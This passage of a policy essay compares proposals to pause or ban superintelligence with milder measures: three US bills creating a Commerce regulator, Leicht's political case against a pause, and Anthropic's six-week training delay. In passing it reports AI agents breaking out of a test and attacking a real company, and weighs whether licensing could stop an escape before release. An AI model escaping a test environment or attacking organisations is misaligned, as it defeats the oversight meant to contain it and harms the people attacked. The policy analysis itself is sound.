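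How much a ban lowers risk depends heavily on whether it lapses or continues by default. A pause with an expiry date ends unless legislators renew it, while the prohibition proposed in October 2025 would continue until its conditions were met. Such a prohibition could outlast the danger, because politicians would have little to gain from declaring superintelligence safe. An expiry date would avoid that problem, but companies could lobby against renewal even if the danger remained.

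A halt could also come too early. If a government stopped AI development for two years and nothing alarming happened, voters might decide the halt had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. This objection was stronger in 2023 than in late 2026, after AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked a real company.

### Whether campaigning for a pause spoils other measures

Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* (2026) argues on political grounds that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. It appeared in March 2026, days after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre bill.

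Leicht thinks AI development has been lucky so far. Developers have little spare computing power for a sudden jump, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause would give up these advantages, and he doubts that the industry that eventually replaced this one would have them.

Leicht also expects any pause that passed to be a bad one. The movement against AI includes people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and extinction, and Axios reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon have joined in opposing data centres. Those worried about extinction are among the weakest groups in this coalition. Leicht predicts that when legislators had to compromise, they would drop whatever only that group cared about, such as limits on what companies develop internally. They would also pass a domestic pause before an election instead of waiting years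 for a treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then move to countries less interested in safety.

Radical campaigns sometimes help moderates by making them look reasonable. Leicht does not expect that here, because moderates have rejected the whole idea instead of proposing a milder version. Democratic critics of the data-centre bill, including Senators Warner and Fetterman, called it "idiocy" and "China First" within hours.

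*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that a pause is meant to gain time, not to restart and hope for better luck. It predicts that national security officials would oppose a pause by the United States alone, and that the president would veto it or seek an international one. In the discussion that followed, someone pointed out that the data-centre bill already included a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without similar laws. Leicht answered that a pause would ruin today's leading companies and push others towards methods that need fewer chips and are harder to monitor. He also thought it unrealistic to expect that officials would be strong enough to delay a popular pause but not to stop it.

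Leicht is probably right that the people most worried about extinction would not control the details of a law. His prediction about moderates looks weaker after the autumn. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The campaign for a ban may have helped, but so may the attack on Hugging Face, and Congress had not passed any of the three. At the least, eight months of calls for a pause and then a ban had not prevented legislators from proposing milder measures.

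Leicht proposes to begin with transparency, safety reports and whistleblower protection, then build up independent auditing, and then fix whatever problems the auditors find. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* asks what he would do if the auditors found that only a worldwide halt would reduce the risk enough. The question is fair because governments would need years to prepare a treaty, and under Leicht's timetable they would not have started by then.

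### The alternatives in late 2026

All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would have AI systems tested and could block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they require of developers.

The FRONTIER Act requires the least. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised that version, which would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

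Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would put the Trump administration's informal practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others without being told to. It would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

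If the argument from loss of control is right, a licence to release a model, like the approval of a new drug, could come too late. Evaluators inside the company might notice the danger sooner, but 18 months is a long time if AI research keeps accelerating. None of the three powers would bind developers in other countries.

Companies can act faster than Congress. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

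The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and its competitors have not stopped. The delay may still be useful if Anthropic spends the six weeks fixing a serious weakness.

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's plan to postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. The plan relied on reaching international agreement before imposing serious domestic rules. The group's later *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules might be better. That would be quicker, but it would revive Leicht's worry that a domestic slowdown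 might never become international.

The table compares these measures with a ban, assuming that each works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Measure | If the argument from loss of control is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide conditional ban | Prevents catastrophe for as long as it holds | Delays cures and growth, perhaps for decades |
| Ban in the United States alone | Slows the leaders but leaves others free to build | Gives up benefits and an American lead |
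| Delay until 2040 | Gains over a decade for safety research | Delays benefits by up to that long |
| SAFE AI Act | Could stop a dangerous project early, if its powers arrive in time | Slows American companies somewhat |
| MONITOR Act | Stops a dangerous release, but perhaps not an escape before release | Delays some useful products |
| FRONTIER Act | Helps if officials recognise the danger and use their power to block | Costs little |
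| Anthropic's training delay | Gains a few days, and perhaps a safer model | Costs one company several weeks |

The stronger measures would do more good if the argument is right and more harm if it is wrong. The exception is a ban in the United States alone, which could turn out badly either way. Supporters who would accept such a ban as a first step need a reason to think that other countries would follow, or that developers there would struggle without American models to copy.

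The milder laws would also make a later ban easier to carry out. Evaluators working inside AI companies would know which projects to stop, and a regulator with several years of test results could make a better case to foreign governments than anyone could in 2026. Even people who doubt the danger can support these laws on their own merits. However, anyone who fears that superintelligence is only a year or two away has good reason to think the laws are too slow.
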